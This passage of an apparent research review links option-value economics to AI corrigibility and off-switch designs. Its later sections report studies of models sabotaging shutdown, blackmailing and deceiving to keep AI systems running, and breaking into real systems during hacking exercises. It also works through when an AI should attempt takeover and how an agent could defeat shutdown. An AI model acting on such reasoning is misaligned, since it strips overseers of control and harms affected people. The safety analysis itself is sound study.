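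Making the robot less confident helps only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot with too much uncertainty deferred more readily but proposed worse actions, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the person is fallible, the robot needs some uncertainty to leave the switch alone, but this doesn't mean that any amount will do.

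*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which even rare errors make asking worse than acting immediately. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average if she always answers correctly, but if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot should book without asking. The answer might be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because the robot mishears her.

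If the error rate is 2 per cent, hearing Alice's answer does the robot no harm, because it can ignore her and book anyway. Deferring is worse because an agent that defers gives up the option to act against the person's decision. Neth's example thus separates the value of learning from the value of giving somebody else a veto.

Neth accepts that a well-informed robot is right to ignore a person who often makes mistakes, provided the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers wanted a robot that is uncertain about human preferences because they couldn't write those preferences down correctly, and they may find it just as hard to give the robot the right initial beliefs. Suppose an action is in fact equally likely to be good or bad, but the robot thinks it is 99 per cent likely to be good, and the person makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. The robot will act immediately, for a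 true expected value of 10, although deferring would have a true expected value of 18.5.

Neth also notes that the guarantee requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that lack precise probabilities, sometimes prefer not to receive free information. People might reasonably want an AI system to be cautious in these ways, but part of the mathematical argument for deference would then no longer apply.

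### Information that only the robot has

A person may make perfect use of what they know and still know too little. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new kind. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

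| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goals as the person and the person is perfectly rational.

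If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make the best decision in all four cases. The average payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. But they also found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the best assistant defer less often.

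Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the robot might instead disable the switch, learn from other sources and then decide for itself. Suppose it can disable the switch and study the person for a day, which reveals for certain whether the action is good but reduces the robot's payoff by 2. This option is worth 20 − 2 = 18. Deferring is still better if the person never makes mistakes, because it is worth 20. But if the person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 17, so the robot should disable the switch.

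Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as a general obstacle. An AI that is unsure of its goal may do best to learn the goal by observing people, and after that it has no reason to defer to them. In terms of quasi-option value, people are a source of information, and that source has no value once further information would not change the AI's decision. This would do little harm if the AI had learned what people want, but an AI that started with wrong assumptions might become very confident in a wrong conclusion and leave nobody able to correct it.

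### Preserving options for other goals

Turner's dissertation proposed a different way to deal with a goal that may be wrong. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent its ordinary reward and subtracts a penalty for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The penalty is

*λ* × the average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, compared with how well it could after doing nothing. The designer chooses *λ* to set how much the penalty matters.

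Suppose a factory robot could take a shortcut that spills paint, lowering its ability to achieve three auxiliary goals by 0, 2 and 4. With *λ* = 1 the penalty is 2, so the shortcut is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2 to the ordinary reward. If the robot instead stole a master key that raised its ability to achieve each goal by 3, the penalty would be 3. Because the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, the robot has reason to keep its options much as they are. In Turner's experiments, agents behaved cautiously even when their auxiliary goals were randomly generated, both in small grid worlds and in a more complex environment based on the Game of Life.

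*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues, instead adds a reward for remaining able to complete tasks that people might assign later. A simple task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular state and 0 otherwise, so in a predictable world, the added reward for a very patient agent depends on how many states it can still reach. The designer gives this added reward the highest weight that still allows the agent to finish its present task. If the only possible future task is to restore the starting position, the agent just avoids irreversible actions.

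Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out when an agent would want to preserve options like this for its own reasons. In their model the agent doesn't know its true reward function until a person reveals it at some later time. They compare it to a taxi driver with no passenger, who waits where they can quickly reach many likely customers. They proved that the agent should balance the reward it expects in the meantime against its POWER when the news arrives. If the average reward is the same in every period and the news arrives after *n* periods, the value of a plan is

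(1 − *γ*ⁿ) × average reward + *γ*ⁿ × POWER.

In this model POWER is part of the agent's own option value, because the average runs over goals that the agent itself considers possible.

Suppose we improve the room so that its one outcome is worth 0.6 per period on average, while the hall's outcomes are still worth 0.5 on average. The agent can stay with an outcome forever, and the discount factor is 0.9. The room's POWER is 0.6 and the hall's is 2/3. The agent should go to the hall if it will learn its goal within four periods, and to the room if learning it will take five or more. An agent that expects never to learn its goal should choose the room, despite the hall's higher POWER.

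The model assumes that the agent can't affect when the person reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that, in a shared world, an agent that increases its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. It might also wander too far away for anyone to reach easily. So a designer who wants the agent to stay correctable has to protect people's ability to correct it, as well as the agent's ability to follow their corrections.

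### Preserving options for people

*Be Considerate* (2021) notes in its appendix on future tasks that the additional reward is based on the agent's own ability to complete those tasks. Suppose an assistant takes the only key to a workshop so that it can work there whenever someone gives it a task. All its future tasks remain possible, but nobody else can get in. An agent that might later have to deliver a loaf of bread even has reason to stop people from eating the last one. A reward for preserving people's options would have to measure what they can do without the agent's permission.

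Some recent designs protect the off switch directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines a small set of utility functions with a penalty adapted from attainable utility preservation. The switch counts as working only if the agent ends up off when it waits and the person tells it to stop. Protecting the switch is a much narrower goal than protecting everything people might want to do, but it is easier to define. The proof covers a version of Garber and colleagues' game, so it applies even when the person and the agent have different information.

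*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the value of avoiding shutdown instead of giving the agent a reason to defer. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how its actions change the probability of running for any given length of time.

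Suppose an agent would earn 3 if someone shuts it down early and 10 if nobody does, and the two are equally likely. If it spends 1 on blocking the off switch, it is certain to run to the end and earn 9. An ordinary agent compares 9 with an average of 6.5 and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent sees that blocking would reduce its earnings from 3 to 2 if the run is short and from 10 to 9 if it is long, so it leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need to be uncertain about anything, or to believe that people make good decisions.

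A more hopeful argument is that none of these designs may be necessary. An advanced AI can't foresee what it will need in the distant future, so it should keep as many possibilities open as it can. People produce new ideas that it couldn't have produced itself, so it should preserve their freedom too.

Kreps's theorem gives some support to the first step. According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), economists can use the possible tastes in his theorem to model contingencies that a person hasn't foreseen. But an agent gains from an extra option only if it will learn enough to use it. Ahn and Sarver's work allows for agents that overlook some of their future tastes, and so would give up nothing to prepare for them. Deep uncertainty can also mean having no precise probabilities, in which case Neth's point about agents that refuse information applies.

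The argument is weaker when it is extended from the agent's own options to other people's. Suppose the agent has the hall's two outcomes, and a neighbour has two others that the agent could seize. If the agent seized them, it would choose the best of four, which averages 4/5, a gain of 2/15 over its present 2/3. If it left the neighbour alone, the neighbour would invent one new outcome and share it. The agent would then choose the best of three, a gain of 1/12, so it should seize the neighbour's outcomes. If the neighbour would share three new outcomes instead, the agent would choose the best of five, a gain of 1/6, so it should leave the neighbour alone.

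Deep uncertainty therefore protects people only while they are more useful to the agent free than dispossessed, and only if the agent can't take their resources and still get their ideas. It gives the agent no reason to preserve options that matter to people but could never matter to the agent. An off switch is such an option if the agent thinks it already knows as much about its goal as people do.

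### What agents would pay, and what would prove the theories wrong

Observations can show that a theorem's assumptions don't fit a particular agent, though they can't refute the theorem. The last column of the table lists such observations.

| Theory | Source of uncertainty | What the agent will pay for | When it gives options up | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real options | The investor doesn't know future payoffs | Time before committing | The project is valuable enough, or delay costs too much | Its timing ignores both volatility and the cost of delay |
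| Quasi-option value | The planner doesn't know the effects of an irreversible step | News that could change a later decision | No news would change the decision, or only acting brings news | It pays to wait for news that couldn't change its choice |
| Bet-hedging | Conditions vary and affect relatives together | Steadier growth for the lineage, at the cost of a lower average | A reliable cue appears, or failures become independent | Hedging doesn't raise the lineage's long-run growth |
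| Power-seeking theorems | None is needed, since the count covers goals the agent might have had | Access to outcomes it already prefers | Its favourite outcome lies elsewhere | Agents with widely varied goals show no tendency towards larger option sets |
| Kreps's theorem | The agent acts as if unsure of its future tastes | Items it might later want | It foresees no taste for which the item would be best | It pays to remove an item from a menu |
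| Off-switch game | The robot doesn't know what a person wants | That person's veto | It becomes confident, or expects too many mistakes | It defers equally often whatever it knows and however often the person is wrong |
| Attainable utility preservation and future tasks | The designer doesn't know the right goal | Keeping its ability to do other tasks | The present task is worth more than the penalty or lost bonus | Corrected goals are out of reach as often as they are without the method |

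## Rivals, commitment and the cost of open options

In the project example, the firm loses a tenth of the project's value by waiting, but nobody can take the project away. Suppose now that a rival takes it during the wait with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − *q*),

so the firm should build now, for 10, once *q* exceeds 4/9. Several weak rivals can be as bad as one strong one. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking the project, the firm should wait when it has five rivals and build when it has six.

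A rival that can recognise good projects does more harm. If it takes the project only when the payoff is 120, waiting is worth 18(1 − 2*q*), and the firm should build now if *q* exceeds 2/9.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two ways to add rivals to the standard theory. An investor can treat expected competition as a higher cost of waiting, or treat a rival's arrival as a random, sudden loss. Both lead to earlier investment, but neither explains why rivals enter when they do, because neither models the rivals' decisions.

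### Two firms and one project

Suppose two identical firms compete for the project, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both try to build at the same time. The table shows what one firm can expect.

| | Other firm builds now | Other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 9 |

Each firm does better by building now, whatever the other does, so both build and expect 5 each. If both waited, they would expect 9 each. A firm with no rival would have waited.

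If the firms expect to compete for a long series of these projects, they may do better. Each can wait as long as the other does, and build immediately on every later project if the other ever builds early. Building early gains a firm 1 today but loses it 4 on each later project, so both will wait if each project matters to them at least a fifth as much as the one before.

Neighbours can also cause delay. Suppose two firms each have a project with the same unknown payoff, which only building reveals. A firm on its own should build now, because waiting would teach it nothing. With a neighbour, it would prefer to wait and watch. Waiting is worth 18 if the neighbour builds and 9 if the neighbour waits too. If each firm has only two chances to build and neither knows what the other will do, the balanced solution is for each to build now with a probability of 1/9, which leaves a 79 per cent chance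 that neither builds at first. The shale drillers in Oklahoma had a similar reason to wait, because they learned from wells on adjacent land.

### What competition does to the value of waiting

In 2002 the economist Steven Grenadier analysed an industry whose firms can add capacity whenever they like, but can never remove it. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, restates the result in terms of the price at which firms expand. Let *η* be the percentage by which the price falls when total output rises by 1 per cent. With *n* equal firms, each expands when the price reaches

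*P*c/(1 − *η*/*n*),

where *P*c is the price at which firms expand under perfect competition. New capacity lowers the price of everything the industry sells, but each firm counts only the loss on its own sales. If *η* is 0.5, a monopolist waits until the income from new capacity is worth twice its cost. Two firms wait until it is worth 1.33 times the cost, and ten firms until it is worth 1.05 times. With many firms, the value of waiting almost disappears.

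Competing firms still wait to invest. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, volatility of 20 per cent and no average growth in demand, perfectly competitive firms expand only when a year's income from new capacity reaches 8 per cent of its cost. An income of 4 per cent would cover the interest if demand stayed the same. The firms need more because new capacity limits how far the price can rise, but nothing stops it from falling. So the fact that competing firms delay doesn't show that they gain from having the option.

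Grenadier assumed that each firm commits at the start to an investment plan that responds to demand but not to what other firms do. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that no firm would stick to such a plan. If one firm built too much, the others would be better off cutting back, and a firm that expected this would have a reason to build early.

Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, worked out what happens when two firms can react to each other. If both follow the simple rule of expanding whenever the price reaches some fixed level, the only stable level is the competitive one, where new investment earns nothing beyond its cost. But the firms can keep some of the value of waiting if the price at which they expand depends on how large the bigger firm is:

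*P*c + *c*/(capacity of the bigger firm).

If the bigger firm expands, both firms will expand at lower prices in future, which cancels the bigger firm's gain from moving first. The smaller firm therefore invests alone until it catches up, and then they grow together. The constant *c* can take a range of values, and waiting has no value when *c* is zero.

Some of these arrangements are fragile. Novy-Marx describes one in which two firms share a monopoly's profits because each immediately matches any expansion by the other. If they observed each other's capacity with even a tiny error, each would keep responding to expansions that never happened, and the arrangement would collapse.

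More rivals don't always make the race worse. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, by Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, presents a model in which an intense race among later investors can remove earlier investors' reason to hurry, presumably because an early start would give them only a short lead.

### Gaining by giving up options

A rival can also make it worthwhile to give up an option permanently. Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 how a firm might use irreversible investment to keep a competitor out. Suppose a firm earns 100 while alone in a market. If a competitor enters, the firm can share the market and earn 50, or spend 20 on extra capacity and fight a price war, which would leave it with 40. The competitor would lose money in a price war, but it knows the firm would rather share, so it enters.

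If the firm buys the extra capacity in advance, sharing the market would leave it with 30 and fighting would still leave it with 40. The competitor now expects a fight and stays out, so the firm earns 100 − 20 = 80. This works only because the firm can't undo the purchase. If it could sell the capacity for 20, it would do so and share the market as before. Irreversibility, which real options theory treats as a reason to hesitate, is what makes this investment worthwhile.

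Novy-Marx argues that this kind of deterrence depends on unrealistic assumptions. If demand never changes and capital never wears out, a firm that moves first can take a lasting lead, with about 58 per cent of the market when *η* is 0.5. If demand grows, there is always another opportunity to compete for, and the smaller firm has reason to invest before the leader can shut it out again, so the leader can't profit from trying to hold its lead.

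The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can strengthen a position. A general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. Promises work in a similar way. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

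Some people would pay to remove options even if nobody else were involved. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this in 2001. In their theory, the value of a menu is

the highest *u* + *v* of any item − the highest *v* of any item,

where *u* is how good an item would be if it were the only one available, and *v* is how tempting it is. Consider a novelist who is renting a cabin to write in. Writing has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, while browsing the internet has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 3. A cabin without internet is worth 10. In a cabin with internet, the novelist would still write, but resisting temptation would reduce the value to 10 − 3 = 7. The novelist should pay up to 3 more for the cabin without internet. This breaks Kreps's assumption that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

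An agent that maximises expected reward feels no temptation, but it may expect its goals to change. The chess robot might destroy its draughts set if it thought someone was about to reprogram it to prefer draughts. An agent that protects its final goals, as Bostrom expects agents to do, may therefore reduce its own later options.

Gallow also points out that choosing from a large menu takes effort, which can make it rational to prefer a curated list. If options have independent random values between 0 and 1, and examining each one subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the best menu has six items.

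The other drawback of having more options is that people with fewer may resent the agent or start to compete with it. The agent can't avoid this by ignoring its extra options, because other people are reacting to what it could do. Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a fair point about resentment, which may not bother the agent at all, but a faster agent can examine more options in the same time, regardless of its desires.

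### Paying to keep poor options

People don't always weigh these costs well. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors. Clicking a door opened a room, and each click inside the room paid a small random sum. Players had 100 clicks, so switching rooms used up a click that could have earned money. For some players, the doors they weren't using shrank with every click and disappeared for good after 15 clicks unless the player clicked on them first.

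In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players changed rooms 7.5 times if the doors were permanent and 16.7 times if the doors could disappear. Switching reduced the two groups' earnings by 8 and 14 per cent, compared with staying in one room throughout. The players didn't know what the rooms paid and had to explore, so these losses don't prove that they made a mistake.

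A second experiment, with 105 people, gave some players a practice round and told others that the rooms paid the same on average. Players changed rooms somewhat less often with this information, but the threat of losing a door had about as much effect as before. In a third experiment, with 86 people, the effect persisted even when each change of room cost an extra 3 cents.

The fourth experiment, with 91 people, tested whether players wanted flexibility or simply disliked losing things. The rooms paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and some players could bring back a door that had disappeared.

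| Doors | Average number of room changes |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.1 |
| Disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Disappear, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Disappear, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Disappear, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

Players who could restore a vanished door for free changed rooms far more often than players with permanent doors, even though both kinds of door were equally useful. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss mattered more than a desire for flexibility. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that flexibility played some part.

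Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, repeated the game with nine doors, 300 clicks and 32 people. Having more doors did not make players more willing to give some up. When all the rooms were equally good, players whose doors could disappear kept four to six of them to the end. When some rooms paid five times as much as others, they kept one to three, so people do abandon options that are clearly bad.

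The habit may also make more sense outside the laboratory. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) points out that keeping options open is natural when good options can turn bad without warning. In Shin and Ariely's game, however, each room's average payoff never changed.

The fourth experiment suggests a test for AI agents. Operators could make a permission free and instant to restore, then see whether the agent still takes extra steps to keep it. If it does, the value of flexibility can't explain its behaviour, and making permissions easy to restore won't be enough to get the agent to give them up.

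### Racing and bargaining AIs

In Carlsmith's example, an AI considering a takeover expects a payoff of 0.9 if it tries now and 0.931 if it first waits to find out whether it would succeed. If there is a probability *q* that a rival AI takes over during the wait and leaves it with nothing, waiting is worth 0.931(1 − *q*), so the AI should act now if *q* is above about 3.3 per cent. If the only danger is that people will improve their security, the AI can still fall back on behaving harmlessly, so it should wait unless the chance of improved security is above about 18 per cent. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is in a similar position.

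An AI that seizes resources early because of rivals is therefore committing itself rather than keeping its options open. It gives up the harmless alternative before it has the information it would like. Rivalry can lead an AI to attempt a takeover sooner, with a lower chance of success than if it had waited.

Rivals and trading partners can also give an agent a reason to accept limits. Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an agent access to its accounts. If the agent uses the access honestly, each gains 10. If it steals, it gains 15 and the company loses 20. The company expects theft and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent accepts a control that makes theft impossible, it gets the access and gains 10, so it should be willing to give up almost 10 to have the control installed.

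But a control that the agent can secretly remove helps neither side, because the company has to believe the control works before it gives access. If the company thinks the agent could get round it with probability *f*, giving access is worth 10(1 − *f*) − 20*f* to the company, so it should refuse when *f* is above a third.

Commitments can also make an agent more dangerous. An agent might arrange for a company's records to become unreadable if anyone switches the agent off, and then destroy its own means of cancelling the arrangement. The agent would have fewer options, but the company would find it much harder to shut the agent down. A monitor that checked only for agents gaining options would miss this.

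### When one agent's options reduce another's

Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another friend suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one friend could have the power to get their choice only if the others lacked the power to prevent it. Tarsney calls such power at least partly rivalrous, and does not settle exactly when an agent that seeks power has reason to disempower others.

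Whether an AI gains power at humanity's expense depends partly on how power is defined. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, there is no general reason to think that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, studied the question with a version of POWER for two agents. They simulated a human and an AI moving around a 31-cell maze. For each of many random reward functions, the human first learned the best way to behave alone. The AI then learned the best way to behave around that human, who could no longer adapt. The two had independent goals, so they had no built-in reason to cooperate or to fight.

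Harris and Suo compared the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | Correlation if they can pass through each other | Correlation if they block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

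When the agents could pass through each other, the human had less POWER if the AI could move to many places from its position. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The AI could therefore harm the human's prospects just by pursuing its own goals, but it had little to gain from restricting the human. Some of this conflict is built into the model, because the rewards depend on both agents' positions and the human therefore cares where the AI is. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other except by blocking its way.

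Blocking changed the far-sighted AI's incentives, giving it the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above 0.9. Short-sighted agents, by contrast, both did better when they kept apart, which made their interests slightly less opposed.

This is a direct example of an agent gaining options by taking away someone else's, which the single-agent theorems don't provide. But it comes from one small maze, and the human can't bargain, retaliate or learn to avoid the trap.

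### If one agent is dominant

Firms race to invest because rivals could take the opportunity first. An agent without rivals is in the position of the single firm, and can wait until it is confident of success. A dominant AI might therefore behave well for longer than one of several competing AIs, and be more likely to succeed when it finally acted.

Trade depends on other agents having something that the dominant one can't take. In the example of the company's accounts, suppose the agent could try to break in, gaining 15 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. It should accept the control and gain 10 only if its chance of breaking in is below two-thirds. Resentment also stops deterring the agent if nobody can act on it, unless the agent cares about other people's feelings for their own sake.

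The effort of choosing and the fear of temptation don't depend on having rivals, so dominance doesn't remove them. It also doesn't remove the conflict in Harris and Suo's maze, where the AI is dominant by design.

An agent that is weak now but expects to become dominant has a reason to prefer promises it can break later. If people want a limit on the agent to last, they need one it can't remove even after it stops needing their trust, and they have to secure that limit while the agent still has something to gain from agreeing to it.

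## What AI systems have been observed to do

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow it. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model might resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. It might also misunderstand which instruction matters more, imitate stories about people and machines that fight to survive, or repeat a habit that training has rewarded.

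### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of the experiment in which the shutdown came before the model could hand in its answers. The researchers ran each variation 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so trying to save its work first counted as resistance.

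| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model hands in its answers | 100% |

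OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

The last row is the most relevant to option value, because an agent with a general preference for keeping its options open would have a reason to stay on after finishing its task. These models showed no sign of such a preference.

In the comments, one reader objected that the models may still have reasoned as Omohundro expected. They may have seen that staying on would help them finish the task, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. Another commenter distinguished this narrow reasoning, about one task and one shutdown, from a general tendency to preserve oneself. The results fit the narrow kind but don't rule out a mild general preference. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. In a third of Gemini's non-compliant runs without an advance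 instruction, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

### Blackmail, threats and whether the action would work

According to LawAI, Anthropic tested 16 models in 2025 as email agents in simulated companies, giving each a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing. The most powerful models very often attempted crimes such as blackmail when this would fulfil the goal or prevent shutdown.

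Researchers often adjust such scenarios until misbehaviour appears, which makes its causes hard to identify. If they tune a scenario that includes a threat to the model and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by varying 12 features of its scenarios independently and at random. It used 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, a model that sorted messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model.

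Six of the features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict with people's aims, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues its own goals. The other six included the date and various instructions. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the variation in behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the same study, reports that giving the model a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, raised misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Telling models not to do things people would disapprove of also had a large effect.

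The scenario feature most relevant to option value is whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. An agent that suppresses a message to keep running would have no reason to do so if the company will discontinue it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this feature had only a small effect, which they took as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. But the scenarios often conveyed this feature subtly, while threats could take up several paragraphs, and nobody knows what the models believed about their chances of success.

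Some of what the study counted as misbehaviour may also be innocent. In one setting, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase. When goals conflicted, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the study counted this as misbehaviour.

Other results are hard to explain as agents keeping their own options open. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises a study in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. Keeping another system running gives a model more options only if it can make use of that system. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that models in a simulated world acted to survive without being told to. Some put their own survival first, while others gave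 up resources for the group or concentrated on reproducing. The paper attributes this to survival reasoning in the human text on which the models trained. Imitation of that text would explain the variety better than a preference for flexibility would, but observing finished models can't confirm where their behaviour came from.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a fictional company. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt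 to hide what they had done.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package. It needed an email account to do this, and thought it needed a phone number to get the account. To buy a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. It sought money only for this purchase, and when it couldn't get any, it found a free email service and carried on with the plan. Bostrom's thesis predicts that agents will seek money because it is useful for many purposes, but an agent that valued money for everything it might buy later would have had reason to keep looking.

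Two of the models also tried to stop, or would have stopped if they could. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, failed because of a fault in the test software, and tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into somebody else's system. An internal research model began exploring the internet after its target shut down on schedule. Anthropic replayed this run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Ending a run gives up everything the agent could still do in it, so the option-value account predicts that the agent will keep going unless those options have become worthless to it. Persistence with an assigned task and the lack of a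 permitted way to abandon it explain these cases much better.

The incidents also test quasi-option value. The models were unsure whether the systems they were acting on were real, which should have mattered because actions on real systems could do permanent damage. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company. A planner in this position should check whether the systems are real before acting, if the answer could change what it does.

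Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 chose its plan and added moderately strong evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, as before, so this evidence had no quasi-option value. But a single unambiguous line identifying a host as part of the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22 per cent of them the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. The model never systematically looked for evidence like this, which would have changed its behaviour.

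Instructions had large effects here too. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about 69 per cent of replays, and in 67 per cent when Anthropic added a record showing that the target company had existed for years. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

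None of the option theories explains why an older instruction has less effect. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since. It had not forgotten the reminder or learned anything that made it less valid. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has already been continuing. *Why did my model do that* similarly traces a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's consistency with its own earlier behaviour.

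Some evidence suggests that training produces such habits. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 on more exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, including some that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10, this version scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a separate simulation, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models did. Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause.

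These are a developer's findings about its own products, and the evaluator METR is to investigate the incidents independently. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 simulations of the incidents, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These results are hard to interpret because, in all the harmful runs, the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake.

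### Paying for information

Researchers can test the theories more directly by giving models ordinary decisions with known payoffs. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. If a problem would certainly make the launch fail, and has probability *p*, then inspecting first is worth

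150*p* − the cost of inspection.

A model should give up at most 15 points to inspect when the chance of a problem is 10 per cent, and at most 105 points when the chance is 70 per cent.

The models inspected less often when inspecting lost them points, and more often when the possible problem was more serious. In one set of scenarios, all four always inspected when doing so lost them no points. When it lost them 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 33 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32 per cent and o3 18 per cent. In the main experiment, o3 inspected in 15 per cent of cases when the possible problem was negligible and in 89 per cent when it was severe.

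The probability of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points for three of the models, while Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected. The theory also predicts a fairly small increase. A planner that cares only about points, and would cancel only for the two more serious of the four levels of severity, should inspect just 25 percentage points more often, averaged over inspection costs of 0, 10, 30 and 60.

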